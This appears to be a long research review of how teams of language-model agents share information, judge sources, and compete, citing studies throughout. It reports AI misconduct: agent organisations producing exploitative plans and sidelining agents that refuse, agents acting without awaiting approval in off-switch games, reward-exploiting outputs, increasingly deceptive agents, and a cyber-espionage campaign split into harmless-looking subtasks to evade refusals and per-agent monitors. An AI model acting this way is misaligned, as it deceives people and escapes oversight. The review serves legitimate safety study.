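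The agents might have failed to share their facts or failed to use them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) separated these two failures using 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, a town must evacuate, and every agent knows that the city to the west has hotels ready and a bridge leading to it. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

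Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so their main failure was not sharing them. Just telling the agents to share all their information worked much less well, with accuracy reaching only 46.7% in a test on three tasks.

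Agents did better when they followed a short procedure. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks and two Gemini models scored above 70%, even though no one told the agents that they had different information.

Larger groups benefited less from discussion. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, and only five for each size, so the exact decline is uncertain. All the tasks were also designed to mislead. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidates and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not with only part of them. The scores measure how well groups handle such tasks, but not how often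 these tasks arise in ordinary work.

### Majorities and authorities

Even when one agent gives the right answer, the agent that makes the final decision may reject it. Huang and colleagues tested two possible reasons: too many agents opposing the right answer, and a high-status agent giving a wrong one.

In the first test, seven agents searched popular news outlets and three checked specialist sources. After five rounds, a summarising agent decided whether a story was true. The story was false, but well-known outlets had published it and it had many likes and views. The correction had appeared only in obscure places. The summarising agent accepted the story in 6 of 10 runs.

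Huang and colleagues suggest that the summarising agent was conforming to the majority, but this fits their tallies poorly, because in four of the six runs that ended in the wrong verdict, more agents had called the story false than true. The summarising agent may instead have been influenced by the popularity and authority of the sources. Every run included those cues, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

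The second test provides better evidence that a majority can sway a decision. A new smartphone was overheating, and a moderator had to choose between slowing the processor and repairing a software fault. The repair was correct. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, while engineers who had read diagnostic logs favoured the repair. Huang and colleagues varied which side had the majority and which option the moderator initially preferred.

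| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Runs ending in the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | slow the processor (wrong) | 2 of 4 |
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | repair the software (right) | 4 of 4 |
| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | slow the processor (wrong) | 1 of 4 |
| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | repair the software (right) | 0 of 4 |

The moderator chose wrongly in 6 of 8 runs when analysts had the majority and in 1 of 8 when engineers did. Starting with the right answer did not make a wrong choice less likely. The majority had a large effect, though the number of runs was small.

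The agreement of seven agents against three would have been good evidence if the seven had reached their view independently. But the analysts had all read the same kind of review, and customers can report that a phone gets hot without knowing why. Their seven votes were probably little better evidence than one. The moderator would have done better to count separate lines of evidence rather than agents.

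To test deference to authority, Huang and colleagues passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The first added risk scores, and the second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases, who recommended a worse treatment. The fourth checked the plan for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The final plan never followed the clinician in 10 runs. The researchers then told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, but also warned them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan followed the clinician in all 10 new runs.

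All the runs used the same clinical inputs, so the jump from 0 to 10 doesn't show how often authority would prevail across different cases. The fourth agent was also a weak safeguard, because its instructions limited it to procedural checks and the biased plan was designed to look safe. Still, a single remark about experience was enough to outweigh the guidelines, even though a warning came with it.

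### When one source lies

The biased clinician was honestly mistaken, but Anthropic also tested whether Claude models notice a source that lies. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts, not models. One of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

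The listener could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. If one scout reports that a road is clear and another that it is blocked, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also reports that the road is blocked, the listener has reason to suspect the first. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it.

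Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the lying became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. But this liar was fairly easy to catch, because it lied about things other scouts could see. A more careful liar would lie only about things nobody else could check.

### More scepticism or more trust

In the scout test, a listener does better by discounting the source that disagrees with the rest, but a group facing a hidden profile needs to believe the one agent that has a decisive fact, even when it contradicts the apparent consensus. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other.

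The two tests conflict only partly. The lying scout's reports contradict other reports about the same road, whereas a hidden fact is new to the group and need not contradict what the others know. An agent that doubted claims that other reports contradicted and accepted new ones would do well on both tests, and Mythos 5 did best on both. Deciding whether to believe a lone agent is hardest when it reports something new that the others cannot check.

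Suppose a team gains 10 by switching from A to B when such a report is true, and loses 10 by switching when it is false. If 70% of these reports are honest, a team that believes all of them gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, while a team that ignores them gains nothing. If switching on a false report instead loses the team 30, believing every report loses 2 on average, so the team does better to ignore all of them, including the honest 70%. A team that could tell honest agents from liars would gain an average of 7 in either case.

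In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On five sets of difficult questions, in subjects such as mathematics and science, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member in relative terms. Telling the team which member was the expert did not close the gap, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. But this tendency also limited the damage when Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the team.

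Encouraging dissent has equally mixed results. Li and colleagues instructed one agent in each group of four to argue against the others on hidden-profile tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Adding a dissenter because it helped one model could therefore seriously harm a team that runs another.

### Trust that depends on the source

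Anthropic argues that trust should depend on who is speaking and what they stand to gain. A court discounts testimony from a witness with a stake in the case but may believe a lone witness who has none. *Under the Influence* (2026) relates this to epistemic vigilance, cognitive scientists' term for the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives.

A team can weight each member's vote by its track record, so that a lone dissenter outvotes the majority only if its record is much better than theirs. If voters err independently, the best weight for a voter that is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% agent should therefore outvote five 60% agents, but not six.

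It is less clear that models use track records when they have them. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a question, answers from two other agents and a history of five earlier rounds in which one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. After training with rewards for correct answers, a small Qwen model scored 86.5% on mathematics when it could read the other agents' reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the agent with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other a right one, the model's accuracy fell only to 81.1%. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse.

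Ignoring the history was sensible in this case because the model could evaluate the reasoning directly. But when both of the other agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% that the same model reached when it trained and worked alone. Zhou and colleagues got better results by having the model first read only the history and write an assessment of each agent, then see the question and the new answers. Even without training, this raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 67.6%. Real colleagues are rarely always right or always wrong, so their records would be harder to interpret.

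Agents do not dependably check what a source claims. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes more than a million trials with six models. The models reliably recognised fabricated statistics in isolation, but treated the same kind of statistic as valid when they had to combine several sources. Sometimes a model noted in its reasoning that a statistic was fabricated and still endorsed the source.

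Agents also lack the institutions that make conditional trust work among people. Anthropic mentions reputation, courts and colleagues who remember. A reputation requires a lasting identity, but an operator can copy an agent, repurpose it or replace it with one that has no history. Someone must also check later whether a claim was true and record the result where other agents will see it. Within a single system, a designer could provide all of this by logging each agent's claims and their outcomes. This is harder between organisations, where an operator whose agent has a bad record can start again under a new name.

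Errors that good sources share remain even when the record is honest and complete. Kohli tried weighting the nine models' votes by their accuracy, and also a more elaborate statistical method. Even with access to the correct answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

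## Why a team of well-behaved agents can behave badly

A team can also fail by doing something that its members would refuse to do alone. Developers train language models to follow rules of conduct, such as not helping with fraud, and mostly test those rules on one model at a time. These tests are enough only if a team is at least as safe as its members, a conclusion that rests on three premises:

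1. Each agent follows its rules of conduct.
2. Each agent sees enough of the job to apply the rules to its own part.
3. If one agent breaks a rule anyway, the others correct it before the team delivers its work.

If all three premises held, a team might even be safer than a single agent, because a harmful plan would have to get past several reviewers. But experiments with simulated companies show that team members often see too little of the job and often fail to correct one another. There is also a theoretical reason why an agent that keeps a rule when alone may break it when another agent is present.

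### The same model alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, wrote 12 tasks in which making money conflicts with behaving ethically.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a simulated consultancy. The requests were modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer lending more profitable and mentions that its best customers are often poorer households and minorities who keep extending their loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns discussed each request by email, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among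 them before writing. Seven language models then graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

In each of the other two tasks, a software team with a project manager and several coders wrote a program. One had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, which the researchers had made more popular on average. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, given that treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both programs by running them on new data, so the results did not depend on a grader's opinion.

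With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agent. In Shen and colleagues' results for the bank's request, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a financial-health programme. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them repeated refinancing and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

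Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single agent's average ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the organisation's on the seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because the single agent refused more often, and refusals scored 6.86 on average. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. This exclusion could have left the single agent with only the milder requests, but a gap also appears within individual scenarios. On a request to expand a social media company, for example, the single agent's proposals averaged 6.53 and the organisation's 3.41.

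### How a team loses sight of its rules

One cause was the division of work. Agents assigned web searches or financial projections completed them without considering how the whole plan would affect borrowers, whereas an agent working alone almost always considered the ethics of the request.

The news task shows how this can happen even when nobody wants the harmful result. In one run, the team's documentation stated that the program should minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which scored each article as

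0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence).

The program therefore put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The team's program also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million, which counted as a better business result. But the formula contains no term for views. The team gained the extra views by accident, because false articles were more popular. This looks more like a programming error than a decision to put profit first.

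The other main cause was that the organisations could bypass agents that refused. When some agents declined to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore received material mostly from agents willing to help.

Suppose an agent working alone refuses a harmful request 60% of the time and carries it out the other 40%. If five such agents decide independently and the work goes to whoever is willing, the team carries out the request about 92% of the time, because all five refuse only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If any one refusal stopped the whole project, the team would go ahead only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Real refusals are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the same agents can still make a team much more or much less safe depending on what happens after one of them refuses.

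Some agents recognised a problem but did not refuse. Shen and colleagues found that when one agent proposed an unethical strategy, others tended to add caveats but leave the strategy in place. They attribute this to training models to be helpful, which may lead an agent to accommodate other agents. If so, the first premise is also in doubt, because an agent's refusals when working alone are weak evidence of how it will respond to a teammate.

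Discussion may shift moral judgements even without a division of work. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and when discussing them in pairs or threes. The groups were more willing to accept harm to someone for a greater total benefit. Whether that is worse is a question for moral philosophy, though in the consultancy the benefit went mainly to the client.

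People can also exploit the division of work. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that would refuse to break into a company's network may agree to write one ordinary-looking piece of code.

### How general is the gap?

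Language models had graded the consultancy proposals, so Shen and colleagues also had 74 of them rated by people who didn't know which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what a plan would do and ignore how cautiously it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent 0.72 and the organisations 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how closely different people would agree.

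The business scores call for more caution because the grading instructions penalise a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, and reward the most aggressive timeline. A consultant that declines to exploit poor borrowers will almost inevitably score badly, so being rated "more effective" partly means being more willing to do what the client asked.

The sepsis scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. A program that treats every patient misses no cases and gets a perfect ethics score, however far it exceeds the budget. Single agents running Opus 4.5, a newer model, mostly wrote programs that treated every patient by default. A team whose program treats only some patients will lose some ethics points, even though a hospital with limited money has to choose whom to treat.

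Shen and colleagues also chose all 12 tasks because they involved a conflict between profit and ethics. The results show that a gap can occur under this kind of pressure, but not how often it occurs in ordinary consulting or programming.

The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
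|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | no significant change | no significant change |

With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only three months after Opus 4.1, the ethical gap between the single agent and the team almost disappeared in two of the three settings, and so did the business advantage. This suggests that much of the advantage had come from being willing to act unethically. On the news task, both the single agent and the team behaved better with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them remained. Opus 4.5 organisations still produced a few very unethical proposals, for instance in response to a request to influence an election.

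Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training explains the improvement, because Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 on agent tasks involving email. The consultancy's agents also communicated by email, so the improvement might not carry over fully to teams that work differently.

Among the other models, the researchers report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 but none for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The lack of a gap is little reassurance about the OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its organisations barely functioned. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The later title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the results better.

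Reorganising the team made little difference to its ethics score. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies, roles and channels of communication. The scores depended mainly on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

### Can reviewers close the gap?

Having agents check one another's work did not prevent these problems in the software teams, where every coder needed another agent's approval for its changes. In one run of the news task, a coder that had no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it, then asked the agent building the ranking engine to approve it. That agent's own code was more balanced, yet it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed.

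Shen and colleagues conclude that simple review does not close the gap. They list experiments with remedies among their contributions but give no figures for them, so the evidence comes mainly from this built-in approval step. They leave separate monitoring agents to future work. A reviewer that saw the whole task, had explicit instructions to check its ethical limits and could block the result might do much better.

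*Artificial organisations* argues for a stronger form of review. It claims that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people through compartmentalisation and adversarial checks, and that AI teams should do the same. Its example is a writing system in which one agent drafts a text and another checks that the facts are supported. This is compatible with the results from the consultancy, because separating a checker from the author can make its judgement more independent, whereas keeping the ethical limits from the agents doing the work makes mistakes more likely. Checking a fact against a source is also easier than deciding whether a business plan exploits people.

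Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment in which a simulated organisation gradually filled its records with false information, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The post speculates that making one agent responsible for the shared record might help.

Any monitor also has to examine the whole team's work. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that examined one agent's actions at a time missed harmful tasks split among several agents.

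### When agents stop waiting for approval

Even a reliable monitor is of little use if the agents won't stop when told to. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the standard definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues (2015), which says an AI system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", such as a shutdown or a change to its goals, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

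*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes when a single agent would choose to be corrigible. In a simple version, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or shut the agent down. Suppose the agent believes that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the plan's value and never makes mistakes would block the plan only when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent waits because it is uncertain about the plan's value and the human knows more.

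Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether this still works with several agents. They first calculate when a single agent will wait for a human who sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's estimate of the plan's value has mean μ and variance σ² (and follows a normal distribution), it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where β is larger for a human who makes more mistakes. An agent is therefore less willing to wait when it is surer of its own judgement or has less confidence in the human's.

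In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Each cell in the table gives the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

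| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects more profit from waiting for approval (0.49) than from launching without it (0.48). Agent 2 also prefers to wait if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without approval. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Neither can now gain by going back to waiting, although both expected more profit when both waited.

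Both agents want the firm to make an actual profit, but they disagree about which campaign will do that. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money. If an agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, so the agent launches its own first to prevent that.

This result depends on the manager making mistakes. With β at 1, a manager who knows a single campaign is worth 1 would still reject it 27% of the time. A manager who never made mistakes could always match or improve on an agent's choice, so waiting would never be worse than launching. The example also uses agents that are barely corrigible to begin with, since their estimate of 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. The model assumes the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and keep their beliefs fixed even though each knows what the other believes. Real agents could often discuss the decision first.

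Corrigibility does carry over to the group when the agents' combined actions are worth the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but describe it as a special case that small changes can break. If two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action alone will expect to add 0.55 once the other agent has acted. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting. An agent that expected only 0.2 would still wait, so small departures from the sum matter mainly for agents already close to the limit.

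An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues describes a case in which trust would solve the problem. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat, and each can act or wait for its government. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do what it expects the other to do. A credible promise to wait would be enough here, but not in the advertising example, where agent 1 would launch even if it were certain that agent 2 was waiting.

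The theory applies to agents that defer because they calculate that deferring leads to a better outcome. A language model that has learned to wait for approval as a fixed rule might not make this calculation, and the paper includes no experiments with language models. For agents that do make it, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing the work so that the combined value of the agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values. In the advertising example, the firm could give each campaign its own budget. If neither campaign then affected the other's profit, both agents would go back to waiting for the manager.

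## Competition for the best output

The two advertising agents became rivals because their campaigns shared a budget. Designers also create rivalry on purpose, by having several agents attempt the same job and keeping only the best result. A judge, which can be a person, program or model, scores the outputs and picks the winner. The quality of the judge largely determines whether competition improves the result or merely rewards the most convincing output.

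### Independent attempts

Suppose a company wants an advertising slogan. The designer sends the same brief to ten agents, and each writes a slogan without seeing the others' work. The judge scores all ten, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A majority vote would be simpler, but it only works when answers can match, and ten agents will rarely write the same slogan.

To estimate the benefit, suppose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of ten independent attempts then averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94% of single attempts. If three quarters of the variance in quality is common to all ten, perhaps because every copy of the model misreads the brief in the same way, the best attempt averages only 0.77 standard deviations above the mean.

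Variety therefore matters more here than in a team, where agents improve the result by telling one another what they know. A contest also rewards risk. An agent whose slogans were always average would beat nine rivals in one contest in 512, while one whose slogans varied in quality as much as theirs would win one in ten. Risk-taking suits the user, because a terrible slogan does no harm as long as the judge recognises that it is terrible.

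Rivals that can communicate may also gain from withholding information. Suppose one of two competing agents discovers a technique that raises quality by one standard deviation. If it keeps the technique to itself, it wins 76% of the time and the better of the two outputs averages 1.20. If it shares the technique, it wins 50% of the time and the better output averages 1.56. An agent trained or instructed to win would therefore have a reason to keep the technique to itself, even though the user would benefit from sharing.

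### What an imperfect judge selects

Those figures assume that the judge always recognises the best attempt. Suppose instead that each score is the attempt's quality plus random noise, and that the noise varies as much as quality does. The highest of ten scores then averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Only half of this reflects quality, so the chosen attempt's quality averages 1.09, and anyone who relied on its score would think it twice as far above average as it is.

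A judge may also have a flaw that some attempts exploit. For example, it may give top marks to any answer with many citations, without checking that the cited works exist. If 5% of attempts exploit such a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that an exploiting attempt always wins, that its quality is average, and that the judge is otherwise perfect.

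| Attempts | Quality of the best | Quality of a noisy judge's choice | Score of that choice | Chance of at least one exploit | Quality chosen if exploits always win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 64% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 3.18 | 92% | 0.17 |

Random noise in the scores makes selection less effective, but extra attempts still help. If the scoring has an exploitable flaw, extra attempts eventually make the chosen attempt worse. In this example, its quality peaks at about eight attempts and by fifty has fallen almost to that of a single attempt. Real exploits may raise an attempt's score without guaranteeing that it wins, in which case the decline would start later.

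Adding judges can reduce the noise in the scores, but not the effect of a flaw they all share. If nine judges with independent errors scored each of the ten attempts, the chosen attempt would average 1.46 instead of 1.09. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli measured among nine language models on a different task, it would average only 1.27.

### Tournaments

The quality of a scientific hypothesis is hard to score, but a judge may still be able to tell which of two hypotheses is better. A tournament turns many such comparisons into a ranking, often with the Elo system used in chess. Each result moves rating points from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the lower-rated side wins. A contestant rated 200 points above another should beat it about 76% of the time.

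*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that develops hypotheses this way. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses, and another reviews them using web searches. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate, and updates their Elo ratings. Another agent refines the hypotheses, and feedback from the tournament guides the next round.

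The agents cooperate even though the hypotheses compete. No agent gains when one hypothesis beats another, so none has a reason to withhold what it has learned. This keeps the variety that rivalry brings while avoiding its main disadvantage.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing, but the system's own ranking agent assigned those ratings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that such tournaments usually amount to one model grading another. Hypotheses that improved only at scoring well with the ranking agent would also gain points.

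Outside evaluations of Co-Scientist are encouraging but limited. Biomedical experts ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5. The experts rated its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Researchers also tested some of the system's ideas in the laboratory. Cancer specialists picked five existing drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three inhibited cancer cells. When the researchers asked for drugs with no previous evidence against the disease, one of the three they tested, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for non-cancerous comparison cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to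 it than the comparison cells.

Gottweis and colleagues describe these experiments as an initial check that falls well short of showing that a drug would help patients. The experiments also don't measure how well the tournament ranks hypotheses, because experts made the final selection and the researchers report no tests of low-ranked suggestions. If low-ranked suggestions had succeeded equally often, the ranking would have added nothing.

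### Debate before a judge

When two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, they also help it evaluate the answers. This is meant to let the judge settle questions it couldn't answer alone.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check five. If the judge picks steps at random, it finds the error 5% of the time. If an opponent has found the error, the judge only needs to check the step the opponent points to. This works only if the opponent can find the error and has a reason to reveal it, and the judge can tell who is right about the disputed step.

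Much of the evidence on "debate" concerns the collaborative kind, which has no judge and ends in a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting without debate, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

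Debate beat a single agent, but voting did better than debate. For Qwen, the whole difference between debate and voting comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the majority answer was correct on 99% of problems before debate and only 76% after two rounds. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting did better even without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like a count of the evidence for each answer. Suppose every agent starts with three units of evidence for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. Each agent then sees five answers, of which three are right on average, and adds one unit of evidence for each. Its average count is now six to four, which is still 60%. Individual agents may change their minds, but debate doesn't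 make them more accurate on average.

This result relies on the assumption that agents count the answers and ignore the arguments for them, which leaves out the main reason for having a debate. Accuracy would rise if good arguments were more persuasive than bad ones, but in the experiments the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so the assumption seems to describe these small models fairly well. Choi and colleagues also tried having agents keep any correct answer, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance. This raised accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, so discussion can help a lot when something prevents agents from abandoning correct answers.

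Later results are similarly mixed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) tests a method that preserves diverse messages during a debate. The method scored 94.5% to majority voting's 90.7% in one test, and 72.2% to 74.6% in another. An immediate vote is therefore a sensible default for questions where agents' answers can match. None of these experiments includes an adversary who exposes errors to a judge, so they provide little evidence about whether that kind of debate works.

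### Training agents to win

A contestant can win by producing better work or by misleading the judge. Training that rewards whatever wins may teach a model to mislead.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

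El and Zou's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The "gains" are percentage points above a 50% win rate, the rate expected against an equal rival, so they don't measure growth in sales or votes. The table pairs each win rate with the harm from the same training run.

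| Task and model | Training method | Win rate against untrained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | imitation only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | with audience comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | imitation only | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | with audience comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | with audience comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
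| Social media, Llama | with audience comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and found between 18 and 26 misleading ones, so this rise could easily be chance. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, as false posts rose from about 17 to 49. But Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training.

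El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audience members who had demographic profiles instead of biographies. On average, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The effect of training to win evidently depends on what the audience likes.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The experiment did not include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it cannot separate the harm caused by rewarding winners from the harm caused by the extra training itself.

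The case for blaming rivalry in particular is even weaker, because a company with no competitors could also train a model on customers' approval, and the model could learn the same false claims. The underlying problem is that the audience rewards claims it can't check.

### Agents that revise their own strategy

An agent can also adapt by rewriting its own instructions after a contest, without any change to the underlying model. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception*, using 50 simulated contracts. Two agents bid for each contract, and each had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and limits. A client chose between them based only on their public statements. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, which could see the profiles and count false claims.

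Before revising their strategies, six models each included at least one falsehood in 84–94% of single-round bids when their instructions did not mention deception. After they reviewed one contest and rewrote their strategies, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of statements containing deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

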